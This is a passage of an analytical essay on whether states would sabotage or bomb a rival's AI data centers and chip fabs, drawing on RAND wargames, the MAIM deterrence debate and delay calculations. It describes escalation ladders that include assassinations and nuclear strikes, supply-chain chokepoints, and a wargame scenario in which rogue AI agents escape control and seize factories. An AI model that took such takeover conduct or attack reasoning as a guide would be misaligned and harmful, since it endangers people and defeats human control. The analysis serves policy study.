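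One commenter on the design had played both The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and an AI Futures game that lasted more than six hours. The commenter learned about as much from each. Both times, the commenter wanted accurate responses to the players' inventive strategies but got whatever the game master had time to improvise. A ruling on how much of the world's compute a missile strike destroys is hard to improvise.

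The designer considered adding TSMC as a player in a new version but doubted that anyone would enjoy the role, since the company would only want to make chips, perhaps expand abroad, and "not get blown up by China". Leaving TSMC out would simplify the game but remove the player with the most reason to resist an attack on the fabs. Nobody would then be responsible for evacuating the engineers or disabling the machines when an invasion fleet appeared.

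## Exercises in which officials and experts recommend but do not act

Players in the games described so far could launch attacks. In exercises run by RAND, an American public policy research organisation, players instead form an imaginary committee of the US National Security Council, hear about a crisis involving AI, and agree on advice for the president. Some have held senior government jobs, so their reasoning should be closer to a real committee's than students' reasoning would be. But RAND's summaries don't describe anyone proposing to bomb a Chinese data center or fab. The closest participants came was discussing electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy, in a scenario about rogue AI.

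### The format and its scale

RAND used the method, called "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 version about an imagined conflict with Iran. Researchers ran that exercise six times in five months, revising it as they went.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how sessions in the new "Day After AGI" series work. Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and need no preparation. The facilitator plays the national security advisor and chairs the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Each participant represents a department without having to imitate any real office-holder. An expert briefs the committee on events 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise looks like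 today's. The participants question the expert, discuss options drafted by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a course of action. The story then jumps ahead, usually to a worse situation, and they advise the president again.

The RAND researchers who run the series expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in response to particular incidents, because the effects of AGI are too uncertain for it to legislate in advance. Notetakers therefore record which questions the participants most needed answered, and which tools and plans they wished the government already had. Girven, writing for the team, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction, so the reports do not count how many participants favoured each option.

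By October 2025 the team had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven. That works out at about 13 people per session. On its page *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND now puts the total at hundreds of simulations. Many of these gave players little reason to think about attacking compute. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* summarises another 26 games, which dealt with problems such as mass unemployment and falling tax revenue. Three of the scenarios bear more directly on whether a government would attack a rival's AI.

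### Two Moonshots and the belief in a lasting lead

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions that began with a report from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announced that its system had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

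Many of the recommendations were about helping American companies go faster. Participants often wanted more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Some also recommended actions to counter China's progress, but Predd and colleagues do not specify these in their summary, and they could be anything from export controls to missile strikes. According to Predd and colleagues, participants also considered options that might help American AI development but undermine stability between the two countries in a crisis. That description fits bombing a data center, but it also fits several milder measures, so it doesn't show that anyone suggested bombing.

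How seriously participants took these riskier options depended on what they believed about first-mover advantage, the benefit of reaching AGI first. If China got there six months before the United States, the United States might catch up, having lost only six months. But if China used that time to build still better AI, the United States might never catch up. Participants who believed the lead could become permanent wanted a more aggressive response. They also recognised that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures, since a nine-month review would leave little time to act against a twelve-month program.

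Some made-up numbers show how much it matters whether an adviser believes a Chinese lead would be permanent. Suppose the adviser thinks that sabotaging the Chinese program would reduce China's chance of getting AGI first by 20 percentage points, and that Chinese retaliation would do the United States 10 units of harm. If a Chinese lead would be temporary and do 30 units of harm, the sabotage would prevent only 6 units on average, so the adviser should oppose it. If the lead would be permanent and do 200 units of harm, the sabotage would prevent 40 on average, so the adviser should support it.

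Doubt about the evidence weakens the case for sabotage. If the same adviser thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the Chinese program is as advanced as the intelligence suggests, the sabotage is worth 8 instead of 40, and it's a bad idea again. But an adviser who puts the permanent loss at 300 would still go ahead, because the sabotage would be worth 12, a fifth of 60. Someone who regards a rival's AGI as the end of their country could therefore justify an attack on very thin evidence.

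In Two Moonshots, nobody knew whether the Chinese target date was realistic, and the American company had an obvious interest in saying that it had reached AGI. Participants wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly and to judge whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem outside the United States, where governments in the crisis had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share.

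Participants disagreed partly because they defined "AGI" differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. Two advisers could accept the same intelligence report and still disagree about whether there was an emergency. Someone who means a system that can do most office work has months or years to respond, while someone who means a system that can rapidly make itself superhuman may think the decision has to be made this week.

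Participants who worried more about China than about AI itself wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, fear of unsafe AI was one of the reasons for attacking a rival. The difference may depend partly on who holds the lead, since a government whose own company claims to have AGI can offer to slow down.

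### Cyber Surprise and the fear of losing access

In Cyber Surprise, the committee learns that the United States may have fallen behind in one important kind of AI. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes RAND's published findings from six sessions in 2025. RAND also includes the scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026.

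American intelligence discovers that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that automates software engineering, including the repair of security flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the system fixes the flaws they had been using. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan also suffers severe cyber disruption just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to China but does not prove its responsibility.

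Many participants wanted to respond aggressively, either by sabotaging LING MAO or by using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Others suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Faster, Please! does not say how the sabotage would have worked, but the emphasis on network access suggests hacking rather than bombs. The account includes no proposal to attack the fabs in Taiwan, which were in danger from hackers and the weather.

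Several participants described the choice as "use it or lose it", a phrase familiar from nuclear strategy, where a government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them early. Here they risked losing a way into Chinese networks. An intrusion that works today may be useless next month, so waiting for better evidence could mean losing the option. A cruise missile has less of this problem, because a data center in range today will probably still be in range next month. The scenario therefore created pressure to hack early but little pressure to bomb early.

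That could change if the participants waited too long. Once LING MAO had closed off all the covert routes, a government that still wanted to stop it would have to negotiate or use physical force. Better cyber defence might therefore make a kinetic strike more likely, because it removes the covert, less escalatory options. The newsletter does not report that any participant made this argument, and a two-turn exercise covering about a week would probably end before it became relevant.

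The participants were eager to act even though they lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and did not know how far comparable American systems had advanced. They also could not tell whether the attacks came from the Chinese government, an AI that its operators no longer controlled, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

Uncertainty about the attacker held the participants back less than might be expected, probably because retaliation and prevention depend on different facts. The United States must know who attacked it in order to retaliate, but to justify sabotaging LING MAO as a preventive measure, it only needs to believe that the system exists, belongs to China and threatens a lasting shift in power. All of that could be true even if a third party had launched the cyberattacks. Doubts about attribution therefore protect a leading AI project less than they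 first appear to, because a rival may want to attack the project for its capabilities alone.

### Robot Insurgency and the need to know who attacked

Smith and colleagues report four sessions, held over two months from the spring of 2025, in which the enemy turned out to be AI. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group was a current or former official, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts.

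In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are occurring around the world, and the government doesn't know who is behind them. In the second turn, a week later, the committee learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

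In all four sessions, the participants' advice in the first turn depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action in places like the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could ruin the best response. Participants also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate or accidental.

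By contrast, participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. They wanted to be confident about who was responsible before acting, but gathering that evidence took time, and the fear of a second attack made waiting seem dangerous. Smith and colleagues do not say how confident participants would have needed to be to act.

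Participants looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. One was to isolate data centers that the attacker might have compromised, disconnecting them so that whatever was running there could not reach other systems. Isolation can be very disruptive, but the chips survive and the owners can reconnect the sites later, so it is much easier to recommend than a strike when the evidence is weak.

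In the second turn, participants in every session wanted to counterattack but were uncertain how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues do not say who suggested the weapons, whether the idea came up in all four sessions, or what the target would have been. It is still the clearest case in RAND's sessions of participants considering a physical weapon against the machines that run an AI. The idea came up only after the organisers had settled who was responsible.

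The agents were running on machines all over the world, including in the United States, so an American president might have had to disable American hardware. Destroying one data center would leave the copies running everywhere else, and many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far. By contrast, a strike on a rival government's largest training site might cause a serious delay even if a copy of the model survived, because the rival would have lost the chips it needed to train the next one.

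Participants had other reasons to be careful with the hardware. They expected their emergency measures to have large effects, of unknown size, on the economy and society. In every session, at least some participants argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled cyberattacks, and wanted a plan to keep AI research going during the crisis. That research requires working data centers. Some participants thought the government might encourage civilians to destroy dangerous robots and other connected machines, but others objected that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery.

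### Attacks on American AI infrastructure

In a fourth scenario, the organisers wrote in the physical attack and made the United States the target. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven sessions played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an online influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about job losses and fears about AI safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

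The players, who included former federal officials, academics and law students, struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time to be useful. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. If someone burned down the substation that powers a data center in Ohio after months of local demonstrations, the arsonist could be a Chinese agent, an angry neighbour, or an angry neighbour who had spent months reading Chinese propaganda. Such a fire, unlike a missile, may leave the government as unsure who was responsible as a cyberattack would. An attacker who wants to damage compute without starting a war therefore has a physical option, although it would probably destroy much less than a salvo of missiles.

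RAND concludes that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against such a campaign. It recommends investing in "asymmetric" responses (ones that differ in kind from the attack) and preparing clear strategies for escalation. Its summary does not mention any player recommending a strike on Chinese data centers in return. China's attack was scripted, so the sessions are evidence about how the victim might respond but not about whether a Chinese government would choose to attack.

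### One side of the table

Nobody plays China in these exercises, so a participant who recommends sabotaging LING MAO can underestimate Chinese retaliation and never discover the mistake. The second turn doesn't expose it, because the organisers wrote that turn beforehand. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn reveals a rogue AI regardless of what the committee recommended in the first. Anyone who had urged the president to move against China in the Taiwan Strait would learn a week later that China had not launched the attack. In a real crisis, the ships would already be at sea and China might have responded, but in the exercise the committee starts again with better information. The facilitator does ask participants to look back at their earlier advice, which may teach them something about acting on weak evidence.

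It is hard to say whether these exercises make participants too aggressive or too cautious. Sabotage is easier to recommend when nobody will die as a result, which might explain some of the enthusiasm for it in Cyber Surprise. But a former official might hesitate to propose bombing Chinese territory in front of colleagues and a notetaker, even if they would consider it in a real emergency.

RAND's summaries do not mention missile strikes, but this is also only weak evidence that participants would reject them. The organisers draft the options, and a group given a list without a strike on it might never discuss one. In a two-hour session with 13 people, each has about nine minutes to speak, and briefings reduce that further. The notetakers are looking for gaps in the government's preparations, so a report that combines several sessions could easily omit a brief exchange about bombing a data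 center.

The exercises also show only how Americans might reason, and mostly when the United States is ahead or level. In Intelligence Rising, the attacker was usually the side in second place. RAND's participants came closest to that position in Cyber Surprise, where they feared that China had taken a lasting lead in cyber AI, and many wanted to sabotage the rival system. This fits the pattern from the role-play games, but one scenario is weak evidence.

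RAND has since begun to study the question more directly with Breakwater, a game about the conditions under which competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress. RAND also wants to know how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks that players will take. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces the game and describes its first findings as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

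## Strategy papers and written scenarios that include strikes

RAND designed Breakwater to explore when a government would attack a competitor's AI program. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had proposed an answer in March 2025, in the paper that introduced MAIM, the claim that the threat of sabotage deters any state from racing to superintelligence alone. They reasoned from what governments would want, and their critics have mostly argued the same way. These writers explain the reasons for and against bombing a data center, which players who choose to bomb one rarely do in full.

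### Why a lead would provoke an attack

Wildeford and Delaney of IAPS, who criticize the argument in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break it into four steps. First, the state that gets superintelligence first could use it to build still better AI, improve its hacking and speed up military research, until even a nuclear-armed opponent could not put up much resistance. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Second, China would rather risk a war than live under it. Third, the United States would rather slow its AI down than fight that war. Fourth, both governments therefore hold back, probably through a negotiated agreement, and the balance of power survives. The roles could be reversed, but most writers assume that the United States leads.

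The argument depends on the gap between the two countries, and a small gap can become a large one. Suppose the United States is six months ahead. If AIs take over AI research and progress becomes ten times faster, that lead would equal five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an intelligence recursion, and they regard an attempt at one as a bid for dominance.

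Besides the risk of domination, a rival has reason to attack because the leader could lose control of its superintelligence, which could then disempower every country, including the rival. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw both motives in their players.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be fairly easy because a frontier project needs a huge number of chips in one place and currently has poor security. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warns that if the United States began a national superintelligence project today, weaknesses in existing data centers could doom it from the start. The concentration of chips is also likely to grow. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists a planned eleven-gigawatt campus in Texas, about ten times the power of the largest site in Epoch AI's database, and argues that such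 campuses will become national assets that need defending.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the covert steps on their escalation ladder to be enough. Missiles mainly serve as a threat that gives even a leader who could defeat every hacker a reason to hold back.

Besides remote sites for large data centers, they recommend that each government declare its escalation ladder in advance, so that the victim of a cyberattack on a data center does not mistake the attack for the start of a war. Rivals should also be able to see enough of each other's projects to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work, perhaps by using AI inspectors that can confirm compliance without revealing secrets.

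Someone defending the paper in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay goes further and says that states should deliberately stay vulnerable. They might agree to keep their compute centralised and unhardened, and one state could threaten to attack a rival that starts building a large underground data center. This trigger would be quite different from the ones in the games, because the attacker would be responding to construction, perhaps years before the AI existed.

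Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs the distinction between predicting that states will behave this way and recommending that they do, and the commenter concedes that the paper could have been clearer. Most of the objections are to the prediction.

### Whether superintelligence would mean domination

China has little reason to bomb anything if AI capabilities keep advancing at a manageable pace and it stays a few months behind, if it can steal the leading model, or if nuclear weapons would still protect a country that lost the race. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that a government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attempt to disable the launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to fire. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies similar reasoning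 to the United States and concludes that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to a country with a nuclear deterrent.

The commenter accepts much of this. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small throughout, neither would have much reason to attack. The commenter even counts stealing a model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap without damaging anything.

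The nuclear objection is harder to answer, but it depends on China's leaders trusting that their deterrent will still work against an AI that nobody has built yet. If they doubt it, they have a reason to act early, while their threat to retaliate still restrains the United States. Delaney puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%. He thinks it might not, because influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and because spies can report what an American laboratory has built but not how it will affect the balance of power.

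### Where the red line would be

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because everyone knows what a nuclear launch is. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no equivalent, so a leader can use "salami tactics", advancing in steps too small to justify a war. An American company might have AIs do a tenth of its research in January, a fifth in April and a third in July. China might regard full automation as intolerable, but on any given day it would have no better reason to launch missiles than it had the day before.

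One of the paper's authors replied under the essay that a usable line would be a developer setting thousands of AIs to work on fully automated AI research. The author argued that the recursion would probably take months, that rivals could detect and disrupt it, and that governments could refine the line over time through official and unofficial talks. This partly answers the objection, because a process that lasts months gives a rival time to act. But a spy who learns that thousands of AI agents are writing code inside an American company still has to work out whether people are directing them, and the company could honestly say that people are.

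Delaney also replies that a threat can work without a precise line. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, but it is still more cautious than it would be if nobody ever fired. Delaney's other reply is that an attacker can reveal its line by escalating gradually. China would probably start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show Washington that it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate.

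The comparison with jets is weaker than it looks. Shooting down one intruder is a limited act that governments have carried out before, so Russia has reason to believe it could happen. Bombing a data center in Texas could start a nuclear war, and if American leaders doubt that China would ever do it, leaving the trigger vague won't make them more careful. The second reply is stronger, but it relies on the early steps being visible, and a covert attack that looks like an engineering failure would not serve as a warning.

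A rival must also be able to see what it is responding to. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could hide data centers underground or spread training across many sites, and that rivals may not be able to tell how dangerous a project's AI is even when the project is in plain view. The commenter agrees that poor visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence but thinks the problem is manageable for now because frontier data centers are few and their security is terrible.

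Delaney therefore advises people who favour MAIM to oppose the highest level of security for AI projects. China is less likely to panic if it can spy on American laboratories, and less likely to need missiles if it can hack them. LING MAO raised the same problem in RAND's Cyber Surprise. But weaker security could also let other governments, and perhaps criminals, steal the models.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

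A government that threatens to bomb a data center has to persuade its rival that it would accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike would probably be worse than a cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence to those of a strike.

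If those leaders regard nuclear war and American domination as equally bad, they should strike only when the strike lowers the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of war. Even a small risk of war can therefore outweigh the benefit of a strike that probably won't stop the project. Using an intercontinental missile would add to that risk, because China's are mostly designed for nuclear warheads and an American officer tracking one towards Texas could not know that it carried ordinary explosives.

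The leader can also use the fear of escalation deliberately. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of threatening massive retaliation, hardening the data centers, and hiding the state of the research so that China can't judge when or where to strike. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on mutual sabotage without agreed red lines. The commenter calls the threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. The threat protects a data center, as physical hardening would, as long as China believes it. If China doesn't believe it and strikes anyway, the United States must either start a much larger war or back down from its threat.

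American leaders might also dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and he again argues that climbing the ladder gradually would show that China was serious.

Another objection is that governments treat training an AI model as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data center as far outside accepted conduct. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM needs this to change. Delaney argues that strategic thinking can shift quickly, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Part of this norm has since weakened. The Intercept (2026) describes Iran's drone attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 as the first deliberate military attack on private data centers. But Iran was already at war, and its targets were not racing to build superintelligence, so a peacetime attack on a laboratory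 would still be a much bigger step. Delaney expects that step to seem less outlandish if the two countries are already fighting over Taiwan.

Wildeford and Delaney worry that the victim of an AI-run attack may be unable to identify the attacker and may lose the ability to hit back. The commenter rejects this objection as a misunderstanding, because MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, whatever weapons are used. In the commenter's view, a kinetic strike is fairly easy to attribute, and losing a data center does not prevent a country from destroying its rival's.

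### Delaying a project or destroying it

The effect of an attack on an AI project is uncertain, whereas a nuclear warhead that reaches a city destroys it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the developer can rebuild, move its training to other sites, or spread it across many smaller ones, and that a determined military program might put its chips underground. An attacker who doubts that the strike will work is easier to deter.

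For MAIM's defenders, it may be enough to slow the project without ending it. Delaney counts China's sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay could close the gap if China's own work continued undisturbed.

But it probably would not continue undisturbed. If the United States struck back and delayed China by six months as well, the original gap would return and both countries would finish later. China has far less compute, so retaliation could even leave it further behind. A strike therefore helps a runner-up catch up only if its rival does not retaliate, but a government that wants more time for safety work or talks benefits from the delay even if both sides are hit. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably agree to limit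 its own AI too, which would make it easier for Washington to accept a joint slowdown.

He gives several reasons to expect a real delay. Compute is centralised now, and protecting it would take a great deal of money and years in which China could catch up. China might also insert hidden code into an American training run, or merely claim that it had. The Americans could then no longer trust their model with military work, even though every chip still worked.

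The steps on Delaney's ladder, from mildest to most severe, are cyberattacks, deniable sabotage (such as paying American criminals to cut cables or blow up a site), repeated assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, smaller nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and a nuclear explosion high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse from that explosion could wreck power grids and electronics across much of the continent and set AI back by years. The attacks most certain to stop the project are therefore also the most likely to start a general war. Conventional missile strikes are an awkward middle option, since they can't be denied and a large country might still recover from them.

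Delaney puts the chance that the prediction comes true at about 25%. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to be disempowered, a 60% chance that it then causes a delay of at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. The same numbers imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, the outcome MAIM is supposed to prevent. These figures are personal judgements. They cover every kind of sabotage, so the chance of a missile strike would be lower. They also depend on each other more than the multiplication suggests, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight on.

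Delaney separately considers whether anyone should want MAIM to work, comparing a future in which sabotage leads to nuclear war, one in which it leads to a long joint slowdown, and one in which China does nothing and the United States races ahead. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a pause, and how much is lost if China shares control of the future. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause could accept some kinetic strikes to force one, but someone who fears nuclear winter above all would not. Delaney doesn't choose between these views.

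### A scenario in which nobody strikes

*AI 2027*, the scenario behind the AI Futures exercise, appeared a month after the MAIM paper. It describes a crisis with most of the conditions for a strike. After China steals the leading American model, the American president authorises cyberattacks on China's national AI project. They do little damage, because China has moved much of its compute into one heavily protected zone and disconnected it from outside networks. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Officials later consider much more extreme measures, but nobody bombs a data center or a fab in either of the scenario's two endings.

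The sequence partly tests MAIM's logic, at least as the scenario portrays the two governments. Sabotage fails and the rival's project continues, so a government following the escalation ladder would now consider missiles. The American leaders have less need to, because they are still ahead. China is behind, but it has a copy of the American model, which might make an attack less urgent for the reason the commenter gave about theft.

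The scenario is calmer than the few AI Futures games that escalated to a world war. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and players in those may still have launched strikes, since the authors chose which events to keep and had to write a single coherent story. The lack of a strike shows that the authors found restraint believable.

### The report that "proposed" strikes on China

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former White House official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers a case that the MAIM debate had mostly left aside, in which China is about to win the race and the United States must decide whether to attack. CNAS, a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August.

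In the passages of the report that TechRadar quotes, Stokes ranks the options. He suggests trying to sabotage the leading state's AGI through spies or hackers, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls kinetic attack "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. Accounts of the report soon made it sound like a plan for war. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents bombing as advice. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, uses the word "proposes".

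None of the report's nine recommendations calls for a strike. The closest is a proposal that the government rehearse, in an exercise, the circumstances in which it would step in to keep China from reaching AGI and the means it would use. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes does, however, want the government to take the military option seriously and prepare to decide whether to use it. At an event after publication, he said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence would justify military action. They would also have to decide which sites to hit, with which weapons, and how to weigh the risk of a general war.

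The options he describes apply if China makes a surprise breakthrough that brings it close to AGI, and also if it already has AGI. A strike before the system exists would aim to delay a training project and would have to rely on a forecast. A strike afterwards would aim to stop a working system, but China may already have moved copies of it elsewhere.

Stokes's analysis weakens the case for acting at either point. He argues that a state with AGI would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance, because it might be unable to turn the technology into wealth and military power. He also warns that AGI may emerge too gradually for anyone to observe the moment it arrives. A president who accepted both arguments would be risking war to prevent an advantage that might never materialise, possibly without being able to confirm that China had crossed the threshold.

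Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, then uses "informed speculation" (his term) rather than a game, drawing on the history of the rivalry between the two countries. The report therefore shows what one experienced strategist considers an option, but provides no evidence of how often officials would choose it.

The Chinese press treated it as a threat anyway. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the state-run Global Times, equated talk of attacking civilian infrastructure with terrorism and warned that the ideas might enter official policy, citing the former officials among the think tank's founders. The newspaper represents the state more than the public, and its anger is partly a performance, but the reaction is relevant to MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to publish their escalation ladders to prevent misunderstandings. If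 a private researcher's ladder, with missiles at the very top, produces this response, Beijing might read an official one as a statement of intent and start moving its chips underground.

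## Calculations of how long a strike would delay a rival

Delaney's 60% chance that China could delay American AI by six months is a judgement about every kind of sabotage. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, written by a researcher Delaney mentored during the project, tries to calculate the delay from physical attacks on compute alone. It simulates attacks of several sizes and concludes that even extensive ones would delay a determined country by roughly one to five years. The country would still reach superintelligence, which weakens the hope that the threat of missiles could keep MAIM stable for decades.

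### What goes into the model

The author begins with the amount of "effective compute" a country needs to train a given model. Effective compute is the work the chips can do multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a training method that needs half as many calculations for the same result, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The author chooses the target models from milestones set out by the AI Futures Project, including an AI that outperforms human AI researchers and superintelligence. The attacker wants to keep its rival from training such a model for as long as possible.

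The next input is how much compute each country will have. The author uses a forecast by Romeo Dean for the growth of global compute. Epoch AI's data supplies the national shares and how each country spreads its chips across sites. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the strike, because the author expects the United States to have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access by then.

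The estimate of software progress comes from the AI Futures Project's own model, in which more compute leads to faster improvement. Researchers need chips to run experiments and, increasingly, to run AIs that design and test experiments for them. A strike therefore slows software progress as well as training, but it can't undo discoveries researchers have already made.

The author then compares timelines with and without a strike. The runs differ in how much compute the attacker destroys, whether it also hits the supply chain, whether it strikes repeatedly, and whether the defender gives its surviving chips to one project.

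### Three sizes of strike

In a minimal strike, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying 50% to 90% of a country's installed compute has very little effect on when it reaches the milestones, because new deliveries soon exceed the losses.

Attacking the supply chain produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. The author estimates that fewer than about ten plants make and package the most advanced chips, and that destroying them would probably remove more than 90% of future compute for years, even if ASML and the memory makers were undamaged. Hitting only TSMC and SMIC, China's main chipmaker, would be enough to delay the rest of the chain.

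A strike on chip fabrication plants causes the longest delay early on, when most of the compute that a project will need does not yet exist. The effect flattens out at about the time powerful models start to appear, since by then the project has most of its chips. A government that waits for proof that its rival is close to AGI has to strike the data centers instead.

A medium strike hits both data centers and chip fabrication plants. The peak delay isn't much longer, but the attack stays effective until later in the race, because a country that has lost its installed chips depends much more on new ones.

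In a maximal strike, the attacker first destroys 90% of the compute and then 90% of whatever the defender brings online each month, indefinitely. This works much better than the other strikes. Adding compute has diminishing returns for research, so losing it slows research more as the total approaches zero. But the attacker would have to bomb the rival country every month, which the author notes would make peace much harder to negotiate.

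In these scenarios, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed the rival by more than three years. The range of one to five years includes earlier attacks, for which a government would have less evidence.

### An illustrative example

A calculation much simpler than the model's, using illustrative numbers, shows where these results come from. Suppose a country's stock of compute grows 2.3-fold a year, doubling about every ten months, and an attacker destroys 90% of it in one night while additions continue as planned. If the stock before the strike is 1, the country has 2.3^*t* − 0.9 after *t* years and returns to its old level after about nine months.

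If the country is aiming for a milestone that needs four times its old stock, it gets there without the attack when 2.3^*t* = 4, after about 20 months. With the attack it needs 2.3^*t* = 4.9, which takes about 23 months, a delay of three months. In general, destroying a share *p* of the stock delays a milestone at *M* times the old stock by log(1 + *p*/*M*) / log 2.3 years. With the same 90 percent loss, a project that needs a tenth more compute than it had before the attack is delayed by nearly nine months, while one that needs ten times as much is delayed by just over one month.

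If the attacker instead stops all additions for two years and growth then resumes where it left off, the same milestone is delayed by two years. If deliveries jumped straight to the level planned for the third year after the halt, the delay would be between ten and eleven months.

The two attacks strengthen each other. One month's additions are about 7% of the stock before the strike and about 70% of what survives it, so cutting them off does far more damage after the strike.

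This version leaves out software progress, so stopping deliveries looks equally good early and late. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year. Adding that rate to the example and generously assuming that no attack slows it gives the delays below.

| Effective compute needed, relative to the day of the attack | Time to reach it with no attack | Delay if 90% of chips are lost | Delay if no new chips arrive for two years | Delay from both |
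|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months | 22 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 3 months | 5 months | 18 months |
| 100 times | 26 months | 1 month | 10 months | 12 months |

Stopping chip deliveries barely delays a project that is close to its goal, because it can finish on the chips it has by improving its software. Losing those chips delays it more, and losing both the chips and the deliveries delays it by much more than the two separate delays added together. The calculated delays after a strike on data centers are probably too short, because a laboratory with a tenth of its chips would make slower progress on software than the calculations assume.

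### Pooling the surviving chips

A country under attack can also reassign its compute, much of which normally serves customers or belongs to companies that are not trying to build superintelligence. In the model, the government gives 90% of the surviving chips, and of all chips added later, to the leading company, which uses them only for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from the medium strike.

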